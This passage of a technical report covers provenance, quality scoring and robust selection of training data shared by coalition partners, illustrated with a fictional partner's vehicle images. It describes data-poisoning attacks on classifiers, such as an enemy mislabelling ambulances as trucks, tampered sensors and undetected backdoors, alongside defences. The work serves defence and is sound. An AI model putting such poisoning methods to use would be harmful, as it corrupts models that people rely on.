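| Cropping | An operator signs the hashes of the original and the crop | Who declared that this crop came from that original | Whether the operator changed anything else |
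| Labelling | An analyst signs the crop's hash and the word "truck" | The holder of the analyst's key gave this image this label | Whether the vehicle is a truck |
| Release | Kish signs a 4778 binding with the label "SECRET, releasable to USA" | Kish attached this marking, and neither it nor the file has changed since | Whether the marking is right, and what Kish held back |
| Receipt | The Americans check every signature and certificate, then add their own dated signature | The file existed in this form when it arrived | Anything Kish did before signing |
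| Training | The ledger links the resized copy to the accepted file | Which version went into the model | Whether the image improves the model |

The camera's signature does not verify the cropped image, because cropping changes the hash. If Kish also sends the original, the Americans can repeat the crop and compare the results. Otherwise, they have to trust the operator's statement that the image was only cropped. If the camera has no signing key, the record begins at the ground station, and the Americans have to rely on Kish's account of everything before that.

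### Authentic but false

An image is *authentic* if it came from the claimed source and has not changed since that source signed it. The image and its label are *true* if they correctly represent what was in front of the camera. An authentic image can pass every check in the table even if the image or its label is false.

A correctly signed image can still have the wrong label. If Kish's analyst mistakes an ambulance for a supply truck, types "truck" and signs, the signature guarantees only that the Americans receive the label unchanged. It may do harm if a busy officer sees "verified" on the screen and thinks it refers to the label. The NSA guidance quotes a warning about content credentials, a civilian system of signed metadata for images, that the metadata alone cannot show whether content is "true".

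Data can be false even before the sensor signs it. An intruder who has changed the software in Kish's camera can make it record a position three kilometres too far south, and the camera will sign that position with its genuine key. Storing the key in a tamper-resistant chip makes the key hard to steal but does not protect the readings that reach the chip. The enemy can also deceive the camera without tampering with it, by transmitting a false satellite-navigation signal or setting out a painted wooden tank. To detect either deception, the Americans need evidence from outside the provenance chain, such as another sensor or a landmark whose position they know.

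### When the record would expose a source

A partner may also remove metadata for good reasons. For example, Kish might hide a camera in a shepherd's hut near a smuggling route. The full metadata would reveal the hut's coordinates, the type of camera and its operating hours, so Kish deletes these fields and signs the image again at headquarters. The Americans can then verify that Kish released the image, but not where, when or how Kish took it. A dishonest partner passing off a three-year-old picture as new would send a signed image with the same fields missing, so the Americans could not tell the two cases apart by looking at the file.

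The conflict is hard to avoid because the details that help a receiver check an image also help an enemy find the camera. *Vector Symbolic Open Source Information Discovery* (2024) notes that even making data findable between defence partners can raise security and privacy concerns. NATO lets the producer decide how discoverable a file should be. This protects Kish's hut, but the Americans can no longer check shadows against the time of day or look for gaps in coverage. They may also not notice when the same report reaches them again through another ally.

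Kish can often share some information without releasing the full record. It can give the month and a 50-kilometre square instead of the minute and the coordinates. It can give the camera a fixed code name, such as "Camera 17", so that the Americans can group its images without being told its location, although the backgrounds of enough images may still reveal it. If Kish is willing to show Britain the full record, and the Americans trust Britain's judgement, Britain could instead inspect it and sign a statement that it is in order.

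Cryptography offers another compromise. At capture, the camera takes each field *m*, such as the position, adds a long random number *r*, and computes a separate hash:

*h* = H(*r*, *m*)

The camera then signs the list of hashes instead of the fields. Kish can send the image and the time with their random numbers, but only the hash of the position. The Americans can verify the signature on the whole list and check the fields they received. They learn nothing about the position, but Kish cannot substitute a different one if it later agrees to reveal it. Without the random number *r*, the Americans could hash every possible position until they found the match, because a region 100 kilometres square contains only 100 million ten-metre squares. The method proves only that the hidden position is the one the camera signed, not that it was correct.

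### Tracing faults back to their source

Provenance shows where data came from and who has held it, but not whether it is true. It is still useful to a receiver who mostly worries about false data, because once someone finds a fault, the receiver can trace it to its source and remove whatever else came from there.

Suppose the Americans hold 40,000 images from Kish when they learn in March that an intruder took over Camera 17 in January. Their records show that 1,200 images came from that camera after the break-in. They can set those aside and keep the other 38,800. Without the records, they would have to discard the whole collection, keep all of it or inspect it image by image. They can also use the records to find images labeled by an analyst who turns out to confuse ambulances with trucks. The records also show which models trained on the bad images and may need retraining.

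An intruder with Camera 17's key can sign a new image and date it to last summer, but cannot make it appear in the American records for last summer, because the Americans added their own dated signature to each image on receipt. Images that the Americans received before the break-in are therefore safe from this intruder, whatever date the camera gave them.

Attribution traces data only to a key, and Kish can always claim that someone stole the key. It also begins only after some other check has found the false data. This delay is often tolerable for training data, since the Americans can withdraw a model and retrain it. But if a false track leads to a strike within two minutes, provenance can help identify the source only after the strike.

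## Quality and value of a partner's training data

Provenance records let the Americans remove Kish's bad images once they know which ones are bad. Before training, the Americans have to decide whether Kish's images are accurate and whether adding them would improve the model, and the two answers can differ. Kish could send 5,000 perfectly labelled pictures of coastal roads that American drones have already photographed, and the model would learn almost nothing from them. Or it could send 500 blurred pictures of mountain tracks, with one label in ten wrong, and improve the model a lot because the Americans have no mountain pictures.

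*Quality of information* (QoI) is how closely data matches the truth, regardless of its use. *Value of information* (VoI) is how much data helps with a particular task, given what the receiver already has. *A Methodology for Value of Information Determination in Coalition Sensor Networks* (Brown and Verma, 2009) drew this distinction for cameras and microphones that American and British forces share with a host country they only partly trust. Ten years later, Verma and colleagues developed formulas for the quality and value of training data.

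### The two formulas

Let *I* be a dataset and *G* the ground truth, meaning what a perfect observer would have recorded. Quality is then:

QoI(*I*) = Δ(*I*, *G*)

Δ can be any measure of the distance between two sets of information. For labelled images, a simple choice is the share of labels that are wrong. If 100 labels in 1,000 are wrong, Δ is 0.10.

Value involves a task *A*, the data *I* that the receiver already uses for it, and new data *J*:

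VoI(*J* | *I*, *A*) = δ(*a*(*J* + *I*), *a*(*I*))

Here *a*(*I*) is the result of doing the task with *I* alone, and δ measures how far apart two results are. When the task is training, each result is a model, and δ could be the share of test images on which the two models' outputs differ. If adding Kish's data changes the American model's output on 80 test images out of 1,000, the VoI is 0.08.

A dataset has the same quality for every receiver, but its value depends on the receiver. Kish's mountain pictures are worth less to Britain if British drones already patrol mountains, and worth nothing to a team building a model that recognises ships.

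### Problems with the formulas

The Americans cannot calculate Δ directly, because they do not have *G*. They can estimate it by relabelling a random sample. If they check 200 of Kish's images and find 20 wrong labels, the error rate for the whole batch is probably between 7% and 15%. The estimate treats the American labels as correct, and a sample of 200 will usually miss a fault that affects only a few images.

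The quality formula also gives worse data a higher score. It measures a distance, so perfect data gets 0. Yet Verma and colleagues propose rules that accept data when its QoI is above a threshold, so software that followed both the formula and the rules literally would reject perfect data and accept the worst.

Brown and Verma's earlier scheme has a similar slip. It gives sensors a trust level of 1 if the receiver owns them, 2 if another coalition member does and 3 if the less trusted host country does. But its rule for comparing sensors treats higher numbers as better, so the host country's camera would outrank an identical American one. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025) avoids the problem by defining quality as *e* raised to the power −Δ, which is 1 for perfect data and falls towards 0 as the data gets worse.

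A more serious flaw in the value formula is that it measures how much the model's answers change, not whether they improve. If all 80 changed answers went from wrong to right, the model's accuracy would rise by eight percentage points, and if they all went from right to wrong, it would fall by eight. The VoI would be 0.08 in both cases. A batch in which someone had swapped the labels "truck" and "tank" could therefore have a very high VoI. The receiver can fix this by subtracting the old model's score, such as its accuracy, from the new model's, which gives harmful data a negative value.

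### NATO's seven dimensions

One number can also hide what is wrong with the data. The Data Quality Framework that NATO (2025) published in August of that year divides quality into seven dimensions:

- **Accuracy:** the values represent the real objects well enough.
- **Completeness:** everything that a particular use requires is there.
- **Consistency:** values do not contradict each other or other datasets.
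- **Uniqueness:** there are no duplicates.
- **Timeliness:** the data is up to date.
- **Validity:** the data follows the agreed rules and formats.
- **Granularity:** the data has a known level of detail, such as how far someone has rounded or aggregated it.

NATO wants members to measure each dimension with indicators chosen for the type of data and its intended use. Some of what NATO calls quality is therefore closer to value in the DAIS sense. Completeness is the clearest example, since a set of daytime images may be complete for one task and badly incomplete for another.

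The framework also recommends attaching the scores and provenance to the data. This could save the Americans time, because they could use a granularity score to see that Kish's images are too coarse before downloading them. However, if Kish assigns the scores, they are only Kish's opinion of its own data. In Brown and Verma's design, the receiver's gateway assigns the scores when the data arrives.

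### The automated data curator

The data curator that Verma and colleagues propose takes in every partner's offers and combines what it accepts into one training set. Suppose Kish offers 6,000 vehicle images. The curator calls on helper services to convert the files to its own format and Kish's labels to its own vocabulary. Other services estimate the quality and value of the result, and the curator then applies its acceptance rules. The rules follow a few templates:

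| Purpose | Template in outline | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | If data from partner P is in format F, convert it with service S | Split Kish's video into still images |
| Relabelling | If partner P uses label L, replace it with label M | Change Kish's "lorry" to "truck" |
| Acceptance by trust | If trust in the source is above a threshold and the label is L, accept or reject | Accept pictures of tanks only from partners with a trust score above 0.8 |
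| Acceptance by quality and value | If quality and value are both above their thresholds, accept or reject | Accept a batch if at least 90% of its labels are right and it makes the model at least one point more accurate |

Converting a small picture to a larger format does not restore the missing detail, and a wrong relabelling rule puts a wrong label on every image it changes. Relabelling still has to come before the quality estimate, or the curator would count every "lorry" as an error. If the estimate is low, the Americans should check their relabelling rule before they blame Kish's analysts.

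To estimate quality without the ground truth, the curator checks how well the new data agrees with data it has already accepted as safe, how evenly the examples are spread across classes (such as vehicle types) and how many independent examples the batch adds. Only agreement is very informative about quality as the formula defines it. Balance and the number of new examples depend on what the receiver needs and already holds, so they are better treated as signs of value. If the curator combines all three in one quality score, a batch with many rare vehicles could score well even if its labels are poor.

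DAIS researchers call the curator's rules *self-generated policies* because software writes most of the detail. People supply the templates and describe the partners and services the curator is likely to encounter. The curator fills in the partners, labels and thresholds, and writes new rules when a new batch, partner or helper service appears. *Self Generating Policies for Machine Learning in Coalition Environments* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) presents an architecture for doing this with little human input. *Generative Policy Framework for AI Training Data Curation* (Salapura, Wood and colleagues, 2019) describes a framework that generates new rules when the availability or trustworthiness of the data changes.

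Automation makes sense because there can be so many rules. Five partners, 20 types of vehicle and three file formats make 300 combinations, which is too many for an officer to revise by hand whenever Kish installs a new camera. But someone still has to choose the objectives and decide how much risk is acceptable. Also, if software sets a threshold from the data, a dishonest partner could influence that threshold through the data it supplies.

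### The 2018 demonstration

*Self Generation of Policies for Training Data Curation*, by Abu Jabal, Witherspoon and colleagues, describes a demonstration at a DAIS ITA meeting in September 2018. The US hosted the curator, and the UK and Kish offered it data. The researchers compared three ways of choosing what to accept:

- **Refuse Kish outright.** A human administrator wrote rules that accepted data only from the US and the UK, because Kish was less trusted.
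- **Accept selected classes.** The curator used statistics on how each country's data was spread across classes to estimate its value. It then wrote rules that accepted particular classes from the UK and Kish, depending on how far it trusted each of them.
- **Measure quality and test the effect.** The curator estimated the quality of each partner's data instead of relying on existing views of the partner. It also checked how the data changed the model's F1 score, and wrote a rule accepting a class from a partner only if the score rose by more than a set percentage.

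The *F1 score* combines precision and recall. *Precision* is the share of the model's "truck" answers that are right, and *recall* is the share of real trucks that the model finds. With precision *p* and recall *r*, F1 is 2*pr*/(*p* + *r*). A model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 of 0.72, below the plain average of 0.75, because F1 gives more weight to the lower of the two.

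The published summary gives no scores for any of the three approaches. It shows that a curator can write rules for individual classes, but not how much Kish's data helped.

Refusing all of Kish's data is simple and protects the model from any errors in it, but it also excludes vehicles that only Kish has photographed. Choosing data by class statistics brings those vehicles in. However, when a class is rare in the American collection, the Americans have few examples to check Kish's labels against, so the data with the highest estimated value can be the hardest to vet.

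### Testing the effect on accuracy

The F1 test measures what the receiver wants, and it works even if no one knows why a batch is good or bad. It also avoids the flaw in the VoI formula, because data that makes the model worse lowers the score. But it needs a test set whose labels the receiver trusts, and it does not detect a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged.

The test set also has to resemble the places where the model will be used. If every American test image comes from the coastal plain, Kish's mountain pictures may not raise the score, even though they would help the model a great deal in the mountains.

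Small gains in measured accuracy can be due to chance. With 1,000 test images and a model that is right about 80% of the time, measured accuracy typically varies by about 1.3 points between random test sets. Comparing the old and new models on the same images reduces this uncertainty but does not remove it. A curator that tests 20 classes from each of three partners makes 60 comparisons. If each comparison has a 5% chance of passing useless data, about three batches will pass even if all 60 are useless. Testing the successful batches again on new images would catch most of these.

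The receiver also has to decide which images to test together. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017) proposes using provenance to group data whose chances of being poisoned are closely linked, such as data from the same sensor, and judging each group by its effect on the classifier's performance. An attacker can probably reach only some of the sensors, so if the Americans tested Kish's images camera by camera, they could refuse Camera 17 and keep the rest. Very small groups are harder to judge because a few dozen images may not change the model enough to measure.

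### The size-and-noise rule

Retraining a large model for every offer is expensive. Verma and colleagues also give a rule that needs only the number of examples and the share that are wrong, called the *noise rate*. They compare training to collecting coupons from random packets. The model has to come across each true pairing of an input with an output, and a wrong example is a wasted packet. With *Q* examples and a noise rate of *ν*, they approximate precision as:

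*p* = 1 − *C*₀ exp(−2*Q*(1 − *ν*))

Here exp(*x*) means *e* raised to the power *x*, and *C*₀ is a constant that depends on the task. Recall has a similar upper limit, 1 − *C*₁ exp(−*Q*(1 − *ν*)). The formulas are better for comparing datasets than for predicting accuracy. If *C*₀ were 1, for example, ten correct examples would give almost perfect precision, but every vehicle recogniser needs more examples than that.

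Both expressions rise with *Q*(1 − *ν*), which is simply the number of correct examples. The receiver should therefore accept new data if:

*Q*ₙ(1 − *ν*ₙ) > *Q*ₒ(1 − *ν*ₒ)

The letter *o* marks the receiver's old dataset, and *n* marks the new, combined one. Suppose the Americans have 10,000 images, 5% of them mislabeled, so 9,500 are correctly labeled. Kish offers another 6,000 images, 10% of them mislabeled. The combined set has 14,900 correctly labeled images, and the rule accepts the offer.

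If 40% of Kish's labels are wrong, the combined set still has 13,100 correct images, and the rule again accepts the data. It accepts any batch that adds even one correct example, because wrong examples do not reduce the total. Verma and colleagues say the rule holds only when the noise rate is small.

The rule overstates the value of the data at higher error rates. If the model only had to distinguish trucks from tanks and a Kish analyst labeled all 6,000 images by tossing a coin, about 3,000 labels would be right by luck. The rule would count these as 3,000 useful examples, although nobody could learn anything about trucks from coin-toss labels. The other 3,000 would contradict the good American labels.

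Subramanyam and colleagues account for this with a standard result from learning theory. When there are two possible labels and a random share *η* of them are flipped, *D* examples are worth about as much as *D*(1 − 2*η*)² error-free ones. The table applies both calculations to Kish's 6,000 images.

| Data used | Correct examples | Equivalent error-free examples |
|---|---|---|
| American images only | 9,500 | 8,100 |
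| With Kish's, 10% wrong | 14,900 | 11,900 |
| With Kish's, 40% wrong | 13,100 | 6,500 |
| With Kish's, 50% wrong | 12,500 | 5,100 |

By this measure, the Americans gain from Kish's batch only if less than about 30% of its labels are wrong. Much of the harm comes from mixing the two sets as if they were equally reliable. If the Americans knew both noise rates and weighted each image correctly, even the batch with 40% of its labels wrong would add the equivalent of 240 good examples, though that is a very small gain for the work of handling 6,000 images.

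Crammer, Kearns and Wortman, in *Learning from Data of Variable Quality*, tested a similar choice in a simulation. They had 12 piles of examples, with noise rates rising from 0.1% to 50%, and trained a simple classifier on the cleanest pile, then the cleanest two, and so on. The best model used the first eight piles, with noise rates up to 10%, and was wrong 1.8% of the time. The four piles it left out contained about 6,900 correct examples, almost twice as many as the eight it used. The size-and-noise rule would have accepted all four. The (1 − 2*η*)² formula does better but would still have added two piles too many. It assumes that training corrects for the noise, which an ordinary training run does not do, so the receiver should leave some margin below the 30% figure.

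Random errors do less damage when there are many possible labels. If Kish's analysts choose among 20 types of vehicle and get 40% wrong at random, the errors are spread over the other 19 types, and "truck" is still by far the most common label on pictures of trucks. Subramanyam and colleagues found something similar in text. They trained small language models on collections with up to half of the samples damaged, replacing or blanking out half the words in each damaged sample. According to their fitted curves, a half-damaged collection was worth about 50% of a clean one for predicting the next word and about 62% for translation. The damaged samples therefore added little or nothing, which roughly fits the assumption behind the size-and-noise rule. But a passage with missing words differs from a clear picture with a false label, so this is weak evidence about vehicle images.

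### Errors that are not random

A model can fail on one class even when the overall noise rate is low. Suppose Kish's 6,000 images include 600 ambulances, all labelled "truck", while every other label is right. The noise rate is 10%, and the rule gives the same encouraging total of 14,900. If the Americans have only 200 ambulances, correctly labelled, then three quarters of the ambulances in the combined set are labelled "truck". The model will probably learn to call ambulances trucks, and more data of the same kind would make this worse. The Americans should therefore estimate the noise rate for each class separately, at least for classes where a mistake could kill someone.

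Overlap between collections also distorts the rule's results. Verma and colleagues remove duplicates before counting, but this can raise the share of errors in what remains. The earlier batch with 10% of its labels wrong at random would show this if 4,000 of its correct images came from a Ukrainian collection that the Americans already have. Without the duplicates, Kish adds 1,400 correctly labeled images and 600 mislabeled ones. The batch still passes the rule because the number of correct images rises to 10,900. In a two-label task, however, the combined set is worth about 8,000 error-free examples, slightly fewer than the 8,100 that the Americans' original set was worth.

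### The order in which offers arrive

*Managing Training Data from Untrusted Partners Using Self-generating Policies* (Verma, Calo and colleagues, 2019) lists the order in which information arrives as one of the problems a rule-writing system has to solve. Order matters because the value of information depends on what the receiver already has.

Suppose the American model has an F1 score of 0.70. Adding British mountain pictures would raise it to 0.80, adding Kish's would raise it to 0.79, and adding both would raise it to 0.81. The curator accepts any batch that adds at least 0.03. If the British pictures arrive first, the curator accepts them and refuses Kish's, which now add only 0.01. If Kish's arrive first, the curator accepts them and refuses the British ones, which now add only 0.02. The two resulting models would be almost equally accurate, but the first would depend on an old ally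 and the second on a partner whose archive an enemy may have entered.

Testing offers one at a time can also miss data that is useful only in combination. Brown and Verma give the example of a location where fixing a target's position takes at least three sensors. A curator that judged each sensor separately would find no value in the first two offers and might refuse both, and so never collect the three it needs.

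The quality estimate also depends on the order in which data arrives, because the curator compares new data with what it has already accepted. If it accepts Kish's mislabelled ambulances on Monday, correct British labels may look inconsistent on Tuesday. The Americans can reduce this risk by starting from data they have verified themselves and by not treating partners' data as safe just because it passed the check once.

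One way to remove the effect of order is to use the *Shapley value*, an idea from game theory that researchers now use to value data. It is the improvement from adding a dataset to those before it, averaged over every possible order. In the example, the British pictures add 0.10 if they come first and 0.02 if they come second, so their Shapley value is 0.06. Kish's is 0.05, and the two values add up to the full gain of 0.11.

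The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share out credit but a poor way to decide whether to accept data. Once the Americans have the British pictures, Kish's will raise the score by only 0.01, whatever their Shapley value is. The Shapley value also rewards copies. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) shows that if someone duplicates a whole dataset, the copy receives half the credit although it adds no information. In the paper's own version, later data gets credit only for what it adds to the earlier data, so a pure copy gets nothing. This suits a receiver whose partners forward each other's images, but it makes credit depend on arrival order again.

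Calculating these averages exactly is slow because ten batches can form 1,024 different training sets, each of which would need its own model. Zheng and colleagues get estimates much faster by substituting a simple classifier that labels each new example based on the most similar training examples. However, a batch that helps the simple classifier may help the real model less.

A coalition may also want to reward partners for sharing early. In *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing* (2025), a mediator can scale each party's level of cooperation by exp(−*γt*), where *t* is when the party joins and *γ* sets how much timing matters. If *γ* is 0.1 per month, a partner that joins ten months late has a level of 0.37 instead of 1, which could encourage Kish to share promptly. The receiver should keep such rewards separate from its acceptance rules, because early data is not necessarily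 accurate or useful.

The Americans usually have time to collect offers of training data for a few weeks and compare them together. If all the batches cover the same kind of material, the best choice under Crammer and colleagues' theory is to take the cleanest batches up to some noise level, so 12 batches require 12 comparisons instead of 4,095. This shortcut fails if a noisy batch from Kish contains the only mountain pictures. In that case, the Americans could use Kish's pictures for now and train a new model without them if Britain later sends cleaner ones.

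## Trusted reference data and the honest majority

Every test of training data described so far relies on something the receiver already trusts, such as a relabelled sample, a test set or data it accepted earlier. If the Americans trusted nothing, they could not tell whether Kish had mislabelled its trucks or they had mislabelled their own. The receiver's two main options are to assume that most of its sources are sound, without knowing which ones, or to use *trusted reference data*, a small dataset that it collected or verified itself.

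### The limit for pooled data

Suppose the Americans combine all their partners' images, and an enemy controls a fraction *α* of them. *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, by Kearns and Li, shows that no training method can then guarantee an error rate below about *α*/(1 − *α*), however much data it uses. If *α* is 10%, the limit is about 11%. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the right answers, can see the internal state of the training program and can insert any image with any label.

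For example, suppose one real vehicle in nine is an armoured ambulance. In a pool of 10,000 pictures, 9,000 are honest, and about 1,000 of those show armoured ambulances with the right label. The enemy supplies the other 1,000 pictures, all of armoured ambulances labelled "truck". About half the pictures of armoured ambulances now have the right label and half have the wrong one, and nothing in the pool shows which is right. If the program picks the wrong label, the model will fail on every armoured ambulance, or 11% of real vehicles. A pool of ten million pictures with a tenth from the enemy would have the same even split.

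The exact limit depends on the program and the attacker. A program that guessed at random would get about half of the ambulances right, and the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) gives a limit half as high, 5.6%. The limit rises to 20% if the attacker can look through the whole dataset before choosing which tenth to replace.

Random mistakes are much less harmful. If a share *η* of labels flip at random between two classes, a model with a true error rate of *e* disagrees with this share of the labels:

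*η* + (1 − 2*η*)*e*

If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a model that is wrong 5% of the time disagrees with 14% of the labels, and one that is wrong 20% of the time disagrees with 26%. The better model still disagrees with fewer labels, so enough data will identify it. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that random noise preserves the ranking of the candidate models. The enemy in the ambulance example changes the ranking by putting all its false labels on one kind of vehicle.

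### Keeping the sources apart

The receiver can avoid the limit by keeping each partner's data separate. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) proves that if fewer than half the sources are corrupt, training can approach the best achievable error as every source supplies more data. This holds even if the corrupt sources send arbitrary data, work together and know the receiver's method. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the usual mathematical definition of successful learning.)

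In the ambulance example, suppose ten partners each supply 1,000 of the 10,000 pictures, and the enemy controls one partner. Nine of the sets each contain about 111 correctly labelled armoured ambulances, while the tenth contains 1,000 mislabelled ones. A correct model agrees with every label in the first nine sets and none in the tenth, so the bad set is easy to spot.

To measure such differences, Konstantinov and colleagues use the *discrepancy* between two datasets *S* and *T*:

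*d*(*S*, *T*) = the maximum, over all models *h*, of |error of *h* on *S* − error of *h* on *T*|

The discrepancy between two sources is the largest difference in error rate that any model the receiver is willing to consider has between them. If one such model is wrong on 8% of American images and 30% of Kish's, the discrepancy is at least 0.22. The receiver computes the discrepancy between each pair of sources, keeps every source that is within a chosen threshold of at least half of the others, and trains on the data from those sources.

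Honest sources pass because, with enough data, any model has nearly the same error rate on all of them. A corrupt source can also pass, but only if its data is close to that of at least one honest source, because there are too few corrupt sources to make up half of the others. Data that close to honest data cannot mislead the training much. The receiver does not need to know how many sources are corrupt.

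Let each source supply *m* examples, let *k* be the number of honest sources, and let *α* now be the corrupt share of the sources. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the guarantee is that the model's error exceeds the best achievable by no more than:

1/√(*km*) + *α*/√*m*

The first term is the error from training on all the honest data together. The second is the corrupt share multiplied by the error from training on one source alone. Both shrink as *m* grows, and the second disappears if every source is honest.

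Konstantinov and colleagues conclude that honest parties gain from sharing data even when some participants are malicious. This is true when the corrupt share is small, but the constants matter in a small coalition. The full theorem multiplies the first term by 2 and the second by 6. With five partners, one of them corrupt, the total is about 2.2/√*m*, compared with a matching guarantee of 2/√*m* for training on one honest partner's data alone. The theorem therefore does not guarantee these five partners a gain, although they may get one in practice. With ten partners, one of them corrupt, the total falls to about 1.3/√*m*.

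### Why merging first loses the guarantee

If the receiver merges the piles before training, the earlier limit applies again, up to a constant factor. For any such method, the enemy can cause an error above *α*/(8(1 − *α*)) with a probability of more than one in 20, even when a perfect model exists and the data is unlimited. This is because merging discards the information that all the pictures of ambulances labelled "truck" came from the same place. No training method can recover that information from the merged pool, so provenance records have to stay attached to the images until training.

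Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources*, studied the value of knowing which source sent each signal in a simpler setting, where each source gives a yes-or-no signal about a yes-or-no question. If some sources are useless but none is misleading, a learner who cannot see the sources can make up for it with at most about 1/*ε* times as much data, where *ε* is how far the average source is from useless. If some sources are fake, their false signals can cancel out the true ones, and no amount of data is enough. The learner who can see the sources also knows how each one behaves, so the result probably overstates the value of knowing only a source's name.

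The amount of data from each source matters more than the number of sources. Konstantinov and colleagues show that if the share of corrupt sources stays at *α* and each source supplies *m* examples, the enemy can keep the error above *α*/(8*m*) with a probability of more than one in 20, however many sources join. Some of the new sources will be corrupt too, and a small set of data is hard to judge. If two of a militia unit's four pictures look mislabelled, that could be bad luck, but 2,000 out of 4,000 could not. The Americans would therefore often do better to ask existing partners for more pictures than to recruit hundreds of small contributors.

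They also have to decide what counts as one source. If ten Kish cameras send their pictures through the same archive, one intruder can corrupt all ten, and counting them separately could give the intruder a majority. The honest-majority assumption is about sources that fail independently, and the number of names on a list may be a poor guide to how many of those there are.

### Weighting partners by their distance from reference data

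A receiver with trusted reference data does not need an honest majority. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each source with the reference data and give it a weight. The weights *w*ᵢ cannot be negative and add up to 1, and the method chooses them to minimise:

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ + *λ*√(Σ *w*ᵢ²/*m*ᵢ)

Here *d*ᵢ is the discrepancy between source *i* and the reference data, and *m*ᵢ is the number of examples from that source. The first part penalizes relying on data that differs from the reference data. The second penalizes relying on too few examples, and is smallest when each source's weight is proportional to *m*ᵢ. The program then trains on all the sources, multiplying each source's average error by its weight.

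The setting *λ* balances the two penalties. A very large *λ* gives the same result as merging all the sources, and a *λ* near zero puts all the weight on the source closest to the reference data. Since the reference data can be one of the sources, this can mean training on the reference data alone. Konstantinov and Lampert choose *λ* by trying several values and testing each resulting model on parts of the reference data held back from training.

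Nobody can try every possible model to find the discrepancy. When there are only two labels, one can instead flip all the labels in one of the two datasets, merge it with the other and train a model on the result. If that model does well, it must be right on one original dataset and wrong on the other, so the discrepancy is large.

Suppose Britain and Kish each send 1,000 pictures and *λ* is 10. Britain's discrepancy from the American reference data is 0.05 and Kish's is 0.15. The best weights are about 0.61 for Britain and 0.39 for Kish. If Kish's discrepancy rises to 0.40, its best weight is zero. The table gives the total penalty for three choices of weights.

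| Weights (Britain, Kish) | Penalty if Kish's discrepancy is 0.15 | Penalty if it is 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.324 | 0.449 |
| 0.61, 0.39 | **0.318** | 0.415 |
| 1.00, 0.00 | 0.366 | **0.366** |

Dropping Kish would halve the number of pictures. In the first case, that would do more harm than the mismatch, and in the second it would do less. With two sources of equal size, the one with the larger discrepancy gets no weight if the gap between their discrepancies is at least *λ*/√*m*, which is about 0.32 here. Kish could therefore send noticeably different data and still have some influence. If both partners sent 4,000 pictures, the cut-off would fall to about 0.16, because the receiver would have less need for a second source.

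### How well the weighting worked

Konstantinov and Lampert first tested the method on classifying Amazon reviews of 957 products as positive or negative. For each product, they used 100 reviews as reference data, 500 for testing, and 100 reviews of every other product as the untrusted sources. The method's average error was 28.9%, compared with 30.1% using the reference reviews alone and 31.2% using all the data merged. The gains were modest, but merging all the data did worse than using only the reference reviews, even though nobody had tampered with any of it.

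The second test used 37,322 animal pictures and 85 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the animal is black. The researchers made 60 groups of 500 pictures, used one as reference data and corrupted some of the other 59. The six types of corruption included shuffling the labels, blurring the pictures and swapping the red and blue colours. The table shows how often the weighting did clearly better than each simple alternative.

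| Corrupt sources out of 59 | Better than reference data alone | Better than merging everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84 of 85 | 0 of 85 |
| 10 | 505 of 510 | 115 of 510 |
| 30 | 487 of 510 | 370 of 510 |
| 50 | 442 of 510 | 468 of 510 |
| 59 | 0 of 510 | 484 of 510 |

The results were about equal in all the other cases in the table. The method therefore kept most of the benefit of the good sources and lost almost nothing when none were left. Methods that took the median of separately trained models did fairly well until about half the sources were corrupt, then fell behind.

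These results are encouraging for accidents such as a broken camera or a scrambled label file. They are weaker evidence about a hostile partner, because none of the six corruptions was designed to get past the check. The good sources were also random samples from the same collection as the reference data, which made them much more alike than two countries' archives would be.

The method can also work in model sharing mode, where Kish keeps its pictures. The Americans can send Kish the reference data and let it compute the discrepancy itself. Konstantinov and Lampert suggest protected hardware to ensure that a source computes it correctly, but Kish would still learn what its data had to resemble. Alternatively, the Americans can keep the reference data and repeatedly ask Kish how its pictures would change a candidate model. This hides the reference data but relies on Kish to answer honestly.

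### When most of the pool is bad

Sometimes the receiver has only a merged pool of data and suspects that most of it is false. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that the receiver may still be able to narrow down the answer. In *list-decodable learning*, a program produces a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. The list's length depends on the honest share of the data. False data does only limited harm if it resembles the honest data, and forms a separate cluster if it looks very different. An enemy who controls most of the pool can create several convincing false clusters but cannot remove the honest one.

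In *semi-verified learning*, the receiver also has a few examples it has verified, which it uses to choose a model from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of examples needed to grow only with the logarithm of the list's length. If each example ruled out half of the remaining models, three would be enough to choose among eight.

Choosing between models can take more work in practice. Two models may differ only on armoured ambulances, and if these appear in one picture out of 100, the Americans would have to verify 100 random pictures, on average, to find the first one that helps them choose. It would be faster to run both models on unlabelled pictures and have an analyst look only at those where the models disagree.

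A few verified examples also cannot remove all error from the chosen answer. Charikar and colleagues bound the error in estimating an average by an amount roughly proportional to 1/√*β*, where *β* is the honest share, so the bound doubles if the honest share falls from 40% to 10%. According to *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025), the error in typical semi-verified results depends on the honest share and does not usually shrink as the receiver adds clean samples. If the Americans have thousands of verified pictures, they might do better to train on those alone.

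### Coalitions of two, three and four

If the US and Kish are the only members and their data conflicts, there is no majority. Charikar and colleagues point out that when half the data is false, it can be an exact copy of the real data shifted by some amount, and then no method can tell which half is right. The Americans need outside knowledge to resolve the conflict. In practice, they know how they collected their own pictures and can recheck some of them, so those pictures can serve as reference data.

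With Britain as a third member, the filter of Konstantinov and colleagues keeps any source that is close to one of the other two. This works if only Kish's data is corrupt. But if the same intruder has entered the British and Kish archives, the two false collections will be close to each other, and the filter will keep them and discard the American one. A receiver that has verified some of its own data should therefore exempt that data from the filter.

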